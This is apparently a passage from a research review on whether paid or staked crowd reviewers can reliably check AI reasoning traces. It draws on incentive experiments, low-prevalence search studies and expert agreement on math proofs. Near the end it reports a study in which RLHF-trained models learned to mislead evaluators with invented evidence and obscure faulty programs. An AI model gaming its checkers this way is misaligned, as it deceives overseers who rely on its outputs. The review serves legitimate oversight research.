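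In 2009, Mason and Watts tested the effect of higher pay on tasks such as putting images in order. According to *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments*, workers did more tasks when the pay was higher but did not do them better. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them. Ho and colleagues suggest another reason why their own result was different. Their proofreaders didn't know how many typos they had to find to be sure of getting paid, so a higher fee gave them more reason to keep looking. TRUST pays reviewers for each segment, and Mason and Watts's result suggests that a higher rate could bring in more verdicts without making reviewers more careful.

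### Effort and skill

Ho and colleagues tried a $1 bonus on four tasks:

| Task | Workers | Effect of the bonus | Did slower workers do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | 1,000 | 1.3 more typos out of 20 | Yes |
| Spotting differences between images | 800 invited | More right answers than under any other payment | Yes |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No significant effect | No |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No significant effect | No |

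On the tasks where the bonus helped, more time also helped, with each extra minute associated with 0.42 more typos found or 0.17 more image pairs judged correctly. The handwriting task left little room for improvement, because workers got 95.2% of the words right without a bonus. Accented speech left much more room, since they got 75.4% right, but extra pay doesn't help someone hear a word they can't make out.

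Tasks of the first kind are *effort-responsive*, meaning people can do them better by trying harder. Four tasks are too few to prove that this is why bonuses work, but the explanation fits the theory of spot checks, in which a penalty motivates care only if care makes the verdict more accurate.

In the flawed stroke trace, anyone who reads slowly can notice that 85 is the man's weight and not his age. Judging whether raised creatinine is good enough evidence of high blood pressure takes medical knowledge, and extra time won't help a reviewer who lacks it. The missing rule for ages 65 to 74 falls in between, since a layperson could spot the gap if they had a list of the rules. A bonus should therefore help reviewers most with slips in copying and arithmetic, many of which a program could catch more cheaply, and least with bad inferences.

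Ho and colleagues suggest piloting a task at a flat fee and plotting the time people take against the quality of their work. An operator could do this using traces with known errors, separately for each kind of error, before spending anything on bonuses or stakes.

### A bonus for checking AI output

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a bonus on reviewers recruited through the research platform Prolific. The reviewers judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, and could search the web. In one version, anyone who rated at least six sentences and got 80% of them right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. On the 280 sentences about which an automated checker was least confident, reviewers without AI help were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to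 chance.

The bonus may have helped with harder sentences. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences where the automated checker was wrong, though this result was barely significant and implies that accuracy fell slightly on the other sentences.

The bonus rule may also have given reviewers little reason to try harder. A reviewer who is right 68% of the time and rates 14 sentences has about a 13% chance of reaching the 80% needed for the bonus. Improving to 73% raises that chance to about 23%, so a substantial improvement adds only a tenth of an hour's pay to the reviewer's expected pay. A reviewer who stayed at 68% but stopped after six sentences would have a 38% chance.

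Extra reviewers and practice seem to have raised accuracy more than the bonus did. Across all 1,918 sentences in the main experiment, individual reviewers were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of five or six reviewers was right 80.6% of the time. In a later round, after people in the same pool had more practice, individuals reached 82.7%, although some of that gain may reflect which reviewers stayed. The majority's 80.6% is well below the roughly 90% expected from five reviewers who are each right 75.1% of the time and make mistakes independently, which suggests that people checking the same sentence often made the same mistake.

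### The threat of losing pay

Mechanical Turk has a mild built-in penalty. A client can reject work, and the worker then loses the fee and some of their approval rating. Ho and colleagues removed this threat for some proofreaders by promising to pay anyone who found at least one typo. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. The risk of losing 50 cents and some reputation thus improved quality about as much as a $1 bonus did. When workers could earn a bonus for quality, the guarantee made no significant difference, so a penalty may add little to a good bonus.

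Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, proposed a harsher rule, under which one wrong answer to a gold question hidden in the task wipes out the whole bonus. In their example, there are three gold questions and the bonus starts at 10 cents. Each right answer doubles it, and "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged. A worker who wants the highest average payment should answer only when more than 50% sure. To set a different threshold T, the operator multiplies the bonus by 1/T instead of 2 for each right answer.

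Shah and Zhou prove that only this kind of rule both rewards honest use of the "not sure" option and pays the minimum to someone who gets every attempted gold question wrong. The rule also pays guessers little. With two possible answers per question, someone who guesses on all three questions gets the full 80 cents one time in eight, or 10 cents on average. Splitting the same 80 cents equally among the three questions would pay a guesser 40 cents on average.

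For verdicts on reasoning steps, the threshold would have to be higher than 50%. Suppose the operator sets it at 80%, so that each right answer multiplies the reward by 1.25. If 85% of the gold questions are sound steps, someone who approves them all unread can still expect to earn more than by skipping them, since 0.85 × 1.25 is more than 1. Skipping would pay better than blind approval only if more than a fifth of the gold questions contained errors.

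Shah and Zhou tested the rule on nine tasks, from labelling images to transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers were paid a fixed amount per right answer, 35 could skip questions under the rule, and 35 used a version with several confidence levels. Both versions of the rule led to far fewer errors among the questions people attempted, at similar cost. Some of that reduction is automatic, because people skip questions they find hard. But on the five multiple-choice tasks, majority votes also usually contained fewer errors when workers could skip, often less than half as many.

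The groups differed in the payment rule and in whether they could say "I'm not sure", so the experiment can't show which difference helped. Shah and Zhou call the experiment preliminary and doubt that workers fully understood the rule after a few minutes. TRUST's reviewers can vote only "pass" or "fail", and a "not sure" option could be worth adding to such a protocol even without a penalty.

None of these workers put down their own money, and they could lose only a fee or bonus they hadn't yet received. There seems to be no published experiment in which people checking reasoning traces post a real deposit. Jain and colleagues' bonus experiment comes closest, but it covered single factual sentences and had no penalty.

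It is also unclear who would turn down such work. When Ho and colleagues told people the terms of the image task in advance, about as many finished under the quality bonus as under a fixed fee. But people who miss a bonus lose none of their own money, whereas a deposit might deter careful people who know they make mistakes and attract overconfident ones, which would make the crowd less accurate.

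### Do reviewers copy the expected majority?

Shaw, Horton and Chen tested 14 schemes, four of which tied pay to quality. These four differed in whether workers were told about rewards or punishments, and in whether quality meant giving the right answer or agreeing with other workers. According to Ho and colleagues, only punishment for disagreement made a significant difference. This supports staked voting, which also penalises disagreement, but it is one significant result out of four.

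In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) studied how 1,988 people played a game about Halloween sweets over many rounds under an agreement rule. In each round, every player in a group privately received either M&M's or a gummy bear from the same house. One type of house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other type 70%, so a player's own sweet was a clue to what the others had. Players then reported a sweet, truthfully or not, and a peer-prediction rule based their pay on one another's reports.

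Under the first rule, honest groups earned $0.91 per player on average, but groups in which everyone always claimed M&M's earned $1.50. By the end of 20 rounds, players had settled on M&M's in 46% of games and on honesty in only about 5%. The second rule paid the same for either unanimous answer, and players settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common, in 36% of games. In exit surveys, players said they chose gummy bears deliberately once they realised the others were more likely to have them. A reviewer who knows that 85% of steps are sound has the same reason to vote "pass".

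Gao and colleagues then tried two rules for groups of four that made unanimous answers unstable or unprofitable. Most groups stopped coordinating, but players did not settle on honest reporting in any game. When players instead earned a flat 90 cents a round, two thirds reported honestly throughout. These players played alone and saw nobody else's reports, so the flat fee may not fully explain their honesty.

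The players could report honestly without any effort, but a reviewer has to read the step to know what to report, so flat pay would probably work less well for reviewers. The players also saw a summary of the others' reports after every round. TRUST's published votes would give its reviewers similar information, and anyone could learn from those votes that "pass" usually wins.

Shaw's result and Gao's may both be right. Someone who judges a few items without seeing other people's answers has little to go on except the items, so they may try to agree with others by trying to be right. Many rounds of feedback make it easier to learn which answer usually wins.

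Some other tests of peer-based pay have had better results. Gao and colleagues cite a 2012 survey by John and colleagues in which psychologists admitted to questionable research practices more often when the Bayesian truth serum set the incentives. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports that a related bonus scheme corrected biases shared by many workers and increased accuracy by up to 80%.

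### When errors are rare

Even reviewers who mean to read every step may miss more errors when few steps contain one. Psychologists have studied this *low-prevalence effect* mainly in visual search, where people look for a target among similar objects. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to between 30% and 40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

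Professionals show the effect too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists. In breast screening, they look for three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

People may miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner, because they want more evidence before reporting one, or because their attention drifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compares searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials, and attributes most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. Money may help, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

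If 85% of steps are sound, errors are already rare by the standards of this research, since Caruso and colleagues count any rate from 1% to 30% as low prevalence. The same miss rates may not apply to written arguments, but the risk matters for certification. Suppose an operator tests a crowd on traces of which half are flawed, and the crowd accepts 10% of the flawed traces and 95% of the sound ones. Suppose also that only 10% of traces are flawed in live use. If the crowd's error rates stay the same, about 1.2% of accepted traces will be flawed. If the crowd instead accepts 35% of flawed traces because they have become rare, 3.9% of accepted traces will be flawed. Operators should therefore measure false acceptance on test sets where errors are about as rare as they are in real work.

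Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items along a continuous scale without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened their idea of what belonged in it. Reviewers who seldom see a real error might likewise start marking clumsy but correct steps as errors, which would increase false rejections.

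Feedback seems to influence whether people become more or less willing to report rare targets. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people became less willing if they learned after each item whether they had been right. Wolfe and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared two of their own studies. A staked protocol gives this kind of feedback whenever it pays a reviewer for a vote, and most of those payments would be for "pass".

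### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only method that worked was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also led to more false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L-like shapes. Adding 50 trials with known targets and feedback to 250 ordinary trials helped them find more of the ordinary targets without more false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 students, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. A further experiment suggested that the extra trials worked mainly by making targets seem more common, rather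 than through feedback.

Airports do something similar by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images of real bags and telling screeners when they have spotted one. Gold questions could likewise test reviewers and keep them alert, but Becker and colleagues' results suggest two limits.

The benefit doesn't extend to errors of other kinds. In one experiment, 160 students searched for targets that could be a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. If an operator plants only sign errors, reviewers may become more alert to them and still pass a misapplied theorem.

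Planting targets also seems to help people look in the right place more than it helps them recognise what they see. Becker and colleagues tracked the students' eyes. Misses in which students never looked at the target fell from 17.8% to 12.5% of trials with a target. Misses in which they looked at the target but didn't recognise it started at about 14% and didn't change significantly. A reviewer who receives one step at a time has little to search for, so most false acceptances would come from looking at an error without recognising it.

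Planting errors is also expensive. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, between a sixth and a quarter of all trials were planted. A second reader may be a better use of the money. According to its subtitle, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, although Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as mixed. A second reader should help most with lapses of attention, because two people are less likely to lapse on the same step than to get it wrong through a shared misconception.

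Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a company that inspects a sample of a worker's labels and pays a bonus if the sample passes a statistical test. They conclude that gold questions, the items planted to check workers, should have nearly certain answers and look like the ordinary work. In their experiments with people who compare AI outputs, such questions revealed more about workers' behaviour than the usual attention checks, which instruct people to give a particular answer. Errors are hard to plant in reasoning traces because they must meet the same two requirements.

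*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring workers by checking whether their answers are consistent with one another, which requires no answer key. This can reveal carelessness when people choose between two AI outputs, but it would not expose a worker who approves every reasoning step, because those verdicts are perfectly consistent.

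## How often experts err or disagree when they check AI reasoning

Pay and gold questions can get reviewers to read every step, but careful readers still make mistakes. TRUST's 30% figure for human experts isn't based on any measurement. Most of the available measurements come from mathematics, where researchers have recruited experts to mark up model-written solutions and proofs to train or test other models. These solutions are reasoning traces, so the experts did much the same job as reviewers in a staked protocol, usually with more help.

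### A million labels from screened workers

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI built PRM800K, a dataset of human labels on the steps of model-written solutions to maths problems. One such step turns 5x = 2(3x − 7) into 5x = 6x − 14. Workers gave 1,085,590 labels to steps from 101,599 solutions. They marked steps as positive, neutral or negative, and in the main phase stopped at the first negative one.

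To join the main phase, workers had to label 30 test questions and match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. In each of the ten rounds that followed, the researchers mixed in another 10 to 20 gold questions. They removed workers whose work quality fell too far and used common mistakes as teaching material.

A 30-question test can't measure a worker's accuracy precisely. If passing took 23 matches, someone whose long-run rate was 75% would pass about half the time, someone at 85% would pass 93% of the time, and someone at 65% would pass about one time in eight. The test keeps out people who are guessing, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone who passes is right three quarters of the time. It also measures agreement with OpenAI's researchers, who could be wrong and who accepted any step that a worker might reasonably call incorrect. The error rate of the finished labels could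 be well above or below 25%.

Labeling errors may not matter much for training a model. About 800,000 labels remained after the researchers dropped quality-control items and unfinished work. If 5% of those are wrong, the model gets 40,000 bad labels but can still learn from the other 760,000. When certifying a single trace, though, correct labels on other traces don't make up for an error.

The workers also had an advantage that a certifying crowd would lack. OpenAI picked solutions that looked convincing but reached a wrong answer, and it showed the workers the right answer. Only 13% of the solutions in the main phase reached the right answer. A worker who saw a wrong answer knew there was an error and only had to find it. When errors are this common, the low-prevalence effect hardly arises, and anyone who approved everything would soon fail the gold questions. PRM800K is weak evidence about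 the harder case for certification, in which a right answer depends on a bad step.

### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave a harder task to better-qualified reviewers. Its annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an entrance exam. They read solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level, and for each solution they had to identify the earliest faulty step or declare every step sound.

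In one example, the task is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, giving 28° instead of 152°. A later step uses the true fact that cos(−28°) = cos 28°. It is hard to say whether that step is right, because it applies valid algebra to a wrong value, so Zheng and colleagues asked only for the first error.

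Even these experts, who only had to check solutions, hesitated at first when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. This slowed them down and lowered the quality of their labels. Zheng and colleagues then gave them the reference solution and answer to every problem. Someone who pays a crowd to check a model's work on a new problem usually has no reference solution to give them.

Zheng and colleagues had three experts label each solution. If the three disagreed, a fourth and then, if needed, a fifth labelled it too, until three labels matched. About 30% of solutions never got three matching labels, and the researchers discarded them, which left 3,400. They also dropped the under 1% of solutions, mostly at Olympiad level, that the experts had passed despite a wrong final answer.

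The agreement figures allow a rough estimate of how often one expert departs from the final label. Suppose this happens with probability e, independently for each expert, and that the departing experts never gather three matching votes of their own. Then:

- The first three experts all match with probability (1 − e)³.
- A fourth expert settles the label if exactly one of the first three departed, which has probability 3e(1 − e)³.
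- A fifth expert settles it if two of the first four departed, which has probability 6e²(1 − e)³.

Dividing the share of labels settled by a fourth expert by the share settled by three gives 3e. Doing the same with the share settled by a fifth gives 6e². Among flawed solutions to the hardest problems, from a collection called Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 47.8%, a fourth settled 25.6% and a fifth settled 26.6%. One ratio puts e at 18% and the other at 30%. The table applies the same method to all four sets of problems:

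| Problems | Flawed solutions: first three agreed | One expert departs | Sound solutions: first three agreed | One expert departs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 66.7% | 11–17% | 95.9% | 1–3% |
| Competition (MATH) | 59.4% | 14–21% | 91.9% | 2–8% |
| Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | 52.8% | 15–27% | 85.0% | 4–11% |
| Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | 47.8% | 18–30% | 80.1% | 6–11% |

These ranges are rough, partly because they assume that every expert departs at one constant rate. If that were true, the two estimates would match. The gap between them suggests that some solutions are much harder to judge than others, and so does the discard rate. At a constant rate of 30%, five experts would fail to produce three matching labels on only 16% of solutions, but they failed on about 30%, even with the easy ones included.

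The estimates also leave out the discarded solutions, on which experts disagreed most. If Zheng and colleagues discarded 30% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions too, the first three experts agreed on only about a third of all the flawed solutions, including the discarded ones. In that case, e would be about 31%.

The estimates overstate how often experts miss errors, because an expert who rejected a flawed solution but blamed a different step counts as departing from the label, just like one who found nothing wrong. The share of flawed solutions that an expert would have passed must therefore be lower than e, but the table doesn't show by how much. For sound solutions, an expert who departs from a correct label has rejected good work, so the last column is a rough false rejection rate.

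Zheng and colleagues also found that 3.5% of solutions with right answers contained a faulty step on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH. On the hardest problems, a reviewer who passed every solution with a right answer would have approved more flawed traces than sound ones. These rates depend on the models, which date from 2024 and earlier, and on the definition of an error, which included missing justifications. Reviewers now would probably see rates closer to those Yeadon and colleagues found for newer models on physics problems, which were 16%, or 1% counting only substantive failures in the main argument.

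Models also differ in how often valid proofs support their right answers. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts read the full arguments behind right answers to competition problems. Requiring a valid proof as well as a right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole proof

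Experts agree much more often when they only have to accept or reject an answer. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic checker by having mathematicians with PhDs or similar qualifications read 600 model-written answers to university-level problems, most of which asked for a proof. A second mathematician independently read 180 of those answers. Both readers had the reference solution, and neither knew which model had written the answer or the checker's verdict.

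The two agreed on whether to accept or reject in 89.4% of cases. Random guessing with the same proportions of accepts and rejects would have produced agreement about 54% of the time. But when both rejected a proof, they named the same first faulty step in only 52.8% of cases, and their steps were at most one apart in 76.9%. If they picked the right step independently and at the same rate, and their wrong picks never coincided, each was wrong about 27% of the time. That is within the 18–30% range from ProcessBench, which suggests that much of the disagreement in ProcessBench was about where the error was, not whether there was one.

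Disagreement over which step is wrong worsens the discursive dilemma for a protocol that votes on steps one by one. If all five experts on a panel reject a proof but blame different steps, every step can still win a simple majority.

The checker reviewed each proof eight times with the same language model and accepted it only if no review found a substantive error. The mathematicians still found substantive errors in 7.5% of the proofs that passed all eight reviews, and in 30.2% of those to which exactly one review had objected. Weighted by how common each outcome was, these figures imply that about 6% of flawed proofs passed every review, while about 61% drew an objection from every review. Both results could not occur if the reviews were independent and had the same chance of missing the error in every flawed proof. The model misses some errors however many times it reviews the proof, and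 it catches most of the others every time. The rule also rejected about a fifth of the sound proofs.

Dekoninck and colleagues collected human verdicts on a larger scale. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it, graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks. Judges averaged about 15 proofs a day, including weekends, though some did much more than others. They had official solutions where these existed. After the first few hundred proofs, they also had a model's list of possible problems with each proof, but not its verdict.

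For about 10% of the proofs, two judges gave a verdict, and they agreed in 90.4% of cases. Dekoninck and colleagues convert this into an error rate by assuming that the judges err independently and equally often. Two judges then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p = 5%, which assumes that judges err equally often on sound and flawed proofs. But a coordinator who reviewed the disagreements concluded that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and that clearer instructions wouldn't have helped. A judge can overlook an error only in a flawed proof, and 57% of the proofs in the corpus were flawed. If every disagreement arose this way, and the proofs with two verdicts were flawed as often as the rest, each judge missed about 9% of the flawed proofs, a figure that matters more for a certificate than the 5%.

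The judges could also decline a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise, and they marked fewer than 3% of their verdicts as uncertain. A staked protocol that forces a vote on every item would lose the protection of letting judges decline.

Experts disagree more when they grade on a finer scale. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had five experts with contest experience score 435 proofs from 0 to 7, a scale many competitions use. Each problem came with a marking scheme that a language model had written from the reference solutions. More than one expert scored 41% of the proofs, and their scores for these were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. In the remaining one in eight cases, experts using the same scheme differed by at least two points. Agreement within a point is also a lenient standard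 for certification, since the difference between a 6 and a 7 may be an unsound step.

### Deciding which errors count

Experts disagree over the first faulty step partly because it is unclear whether a harmless slip counts as a fault. If a long proof has a harmless slip on line 3 and a fatal gap on line 12, one expert may mark line 3 and another line 12.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdvancedMathBench* that the earliest local problem in a proof often doesn't determine whether the proof is valid. They therefore had experts with PhD-level training read each of 888 model-written proofs to the end and separate fatal errors, which break the whole argument, from recoverable ones, such as slips in notation that a small correction would fix. This approach is well suited to assessing trace-level correctness, but it is harder for reviewers, who have to judge how serious an error is as well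 as spot it.

The AdvancedMathBench paper also reports that experts agreed 96.7% of the time with a language model's scoring of other models' critiques. The model scored the critiques by comparing them with the experts' written analysis, so the figure doesn't measure how often two experts agree about a proof.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter rule, which counts any step that builds on an error as incorrect. In the cosine example, ProcessBench would record one faulty step, while *Hard2Verify* would also mark every later step that uses the result, including the one with the true fact about cos(−28°). Its annotators marked 780 of 1,860 steps as incorrect, but an unknown share of those were marked only because they built on an earlier mistake. Step-level error rates from these projects are therefore not interchangeable. A reviewer who sees one segment at a time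 can't apply the stricter rule, because it depends on whether the earlier steps were right.

Under strict counting, a solution is sound only if every step is right. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions met that standard.

### How long careful checking takes

Hard2Verify also best shows how much work careful step labeling takes. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by three leading models of 2025 to recent Olympiad-level problems, most of them proofs. The company Turing supplied 52 annotators, 35 of them with at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators had reference solutions and could use the internet, Python, mathematical software and language models. After one annotator marked a solution, it went through three rounds of review.

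The first marking took 90 minutes on average and the reviews took 63. The longest solution took up to four hours, and the whole project took more than 500. Solutions had about nine steps each, so the first marking alone covered roughly six steps an hour, a tenth of the pace used in TRUST's profit calculation.

At $50 an hour, the median rate advertised for such work, the first marking would cost about $8 per step and the full process about $14. One annotator handled a whole solution, so they had to understand the problem only once for all nine steps. Sending each step to different people would mean paying each of them to understand the problem, or having them check steps without understanding it.

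The reviews in Hard2Verify started from an existing annotation, so they show what it takes to produce labels that several people accept, but not how often independent experts would have reached the same labels. Having four people look at each step may have removed most of the careless mistakes, but a reviewer who sees a step already marked "correct" has less reason to doubt it.

### Outside mathematics

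Factual claims are often less clear-cut than proofs, which are either valid or not, at least in principle. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) studied test sets that label whether a document supports a statement. After removing statements too vague to check, they ran four language models on 1,749 examples from 14 published sets. They then selected 344 cases in which a model had contradicted the published label and three AI judges had found nothing wrong with its reasoning.

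Two of the researchers read each of these cases and judged whether the model's written reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable. This is one of the closest parallels outside mathematics to reviewing a trace. The reviewers could consult ChatGPT, and a case took about four minutes on average. The two agreed in 52.4% of cases.

That rate is low partly because Seo and colleagues had selected the cases for difficulty. Some had no single right answer. In one, the verdict depends on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are both names for Manchester United. But in 106 cases, the two researchers disagreed about the reasoning even though neither saw anything debatable. If those cases were clear, one researcher was wrong each time. That is 106 errors in 688 judgements, or about 15%, not counting any mistakes they both made. The researchers reviewed these cases, along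 with 65 in which they had agreed about the reasoning but not about whether it was debatable, and revised their labels.

Of the 1,749 examples, they judged 117 (6.7%) to have wrong published labels and another 159 (9.1%) to be ambiguous. The true shares may be higher, because nobody reread the examples on which the models had agreed with the label. The published labels were the final labels from earlier annotation projects, and operators might well have used them as gold questions.

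### Why agreement is not accuracy

Most of these studies report how often two people agree, because nobody knows the right answer for certain. Agreement can be much higher or lower than accuracy. Reviewers who approve everything always agree, however many errors they miss. But two careful experts may each find a different real error in the same proof, and so disagree about the first faulty step even though both were right to reject the proof.

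An error that both reviewers miss also counts as agreement. If both reviewers err with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they agree with probability:

1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

The same 90.4% agreement in the Open Proof Corpus is then compatible with very different error rates:

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Error rate of each judge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 7% |
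| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 20% |

A correlation of 0.77 would raise the error rate to 30%. Nothing suggests that it was that high, but the judges had similar training, read the same official solutions and saw the same list of possible problems from the same model. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether the list biased the judges towards the model's verdict. A model's verdicts matched the judges' about as often after they introduced the list as before, which suggests little bias, but both judges could still have missed errors that the list left out.

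The distinction between agreement and accuracy also affects comparisons with AI. Dekoninck and colleagues put the human score at 90.4% in a table where GPT-5 scores up to 90.8%. Both numbers are rates of agreement with a human judge, so comparing them is reasonable, although they come from different samples. Neither measures accuracy, because each judge is right about 95% of the time by the corpus's own estimate.

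Gold questions can narrow the range if their answers don't depend on anyone's opinion, as with formal proofs that a computer has checked. If reviewers agree with each other 90% of the time but miss 20% of planted errors, their misses are strongly correlated, at least for that kind of error.

### Is an error rate of 30% realistic?

The table collects the main results, along with Jain and colleagues' figures for crowd workers who checked single sentences.

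| Task | Reviewers | Aids | Error or disagreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the first error in a flawed grade-school solution | Doctoral-level mathematicians | Reference solution | One expert departs from the label 11–17% of the time | Zheng and colleagues |
| Find the first error in a flawed Olympiad-level solution (Omni-MATH) | Doctoral-level mathematicians | Reference solution | One expert departs 18–30% of the time, or about 31% with an allowance for discards | Zheng and colleagues |
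| Recognise a sound Olympiad-level solution (Omni-MATH) | Doctoral-level mathematicians | Reference solution | One expert departs 6–11% of the time | Zheng and colleagues |
| Accept or reject a university-level proof | Mathematicians with PhDs or similar | Reference solution | Two experts disagree on 10.6% | Fang and colleagues |
| Name the first faulty step in a proof that both rejected | Mathematicians with PhDs or similar | Reference solution | Two experts differ on 47.2% | Fang and colleagues |
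| Accept or reject a competition proof | Former Olympiad contestants and finalists | Official solution, AI list of possible problems | Two judges disagree on 9.6% | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| Score a competition proof from 0 to 7 | Experts with contest experience | Reference solution, marking scheme | Scores differ by two or more points in 12.5% | Ma and colleagues |
| Judge a model's reasoning about a hard factual claim | AI researchers | Source document, ChatGPT | Two researchers disagree on 47.6% | Seo and colleagues |
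| Judge a single factual sentence | Crowd workers | Web search | One worker is wrong on 25%, or about a third of the hardest sentences | Jain and colleagues |

The agreement figures suggest that qualified experts err between 5% and 10% of the time when they see the whole proof and a reference solution and only have to accept or reject the proof. The rate may be a little over 10% if the experts share many blind spots. An estimate of 30% is too high for this task, but about right for experts who have to name the exact faulty step in a hard solution.

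TRUST's reviewers would have no reference solution, would see only one segment and those directly above it, and would have minutes instead of an hour. Each difference probably makes errors more likely. The only direct evidence is Zheng and colleagues' remark that their experts worked more slowly and less well without reference solutions, but they don't say by how much. A 30% error rate is plausible for real experts under TRUST's conditions, and may be too low for difficult mathematics.

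An error rate of 30% is almost certainly too low an estimate for a general crowd checking specialist material. Jain and colleagues' workers erred close to 30% of the time on everyday factual sentences that they could look up. Few of them could use a web search to check whether a step in a topology proof follows from the one before, and a person who can't follow the argument at all will be wrong about half the time, or will approve everything.

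A single error rate also can't describe both missed errors and false alarms. In ProcessBench, experts disagreed with the label about three times as often on flawed solutions as on sound ones, though some of that gap comes from disagreements over where the error was. Its solutions and labels are public, so an operator could give some of the solutions to its own reviewers one segment at a time, without reference solutions, and count how many flawed ones they accept. About 320 flawed solutions would be enough to estimate a miss rate near 30% to within five percentage points, provided that the reviewers don't look up the labels.

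## Experiments with reviewers who are misled, assisted or replaced by AI

An error rate measured on one model's traces may not hold for the next model, especially if its developers trained it to win reviewers' approval. Reviewers may also have AI help, either from the operator or from a chatbot in another window. Such training and AI help can each change how often reviewers err and lead many of them to make the same mistake.

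### Training a model on approval

AI companies commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. It can get higher ratings by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid people to judge outputs from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. A correct verdict earned $3 instead of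 $1.50 for a question and up to $9 for a program.

The training barely improved the outputs, but people accepted many more of the wrong ones:

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on verdicts about similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
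| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

The evaluators tried just as hard after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained models defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and their arguments no longer switched sides partway through. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

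These models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the rewards were stand-ins for live human approval, so the figures don't give a rate for current models. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. The danger comes from training a model against a weak check, and a staked crowd could be such a check. A developer who used TRUST's verdicts as a training reward would teach the model to produce whatever the crowd accepts.

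A larger crowd would not necessarily help. If each reviewer independently accepts 41.0% of wrong answers, a majority vote of five reviewers accepts 33%. If each accepts 65.1%, the majority vote accepts 77%.

The evaluators' errors weren't independent either. For programs, one person's verdict correlated with the truth at 0.49, and two people's verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63. If their errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Something besides the truth must have influenced their verdicts in the same way, probably their tests, since a faulty program that passes the obvious tests will fool most people who rely on them. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Whether a program passed the two simplest tests correlated with a person's verdict at 0.59, more strongly than whether the program worked.

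### Convincing traces and confident assistants

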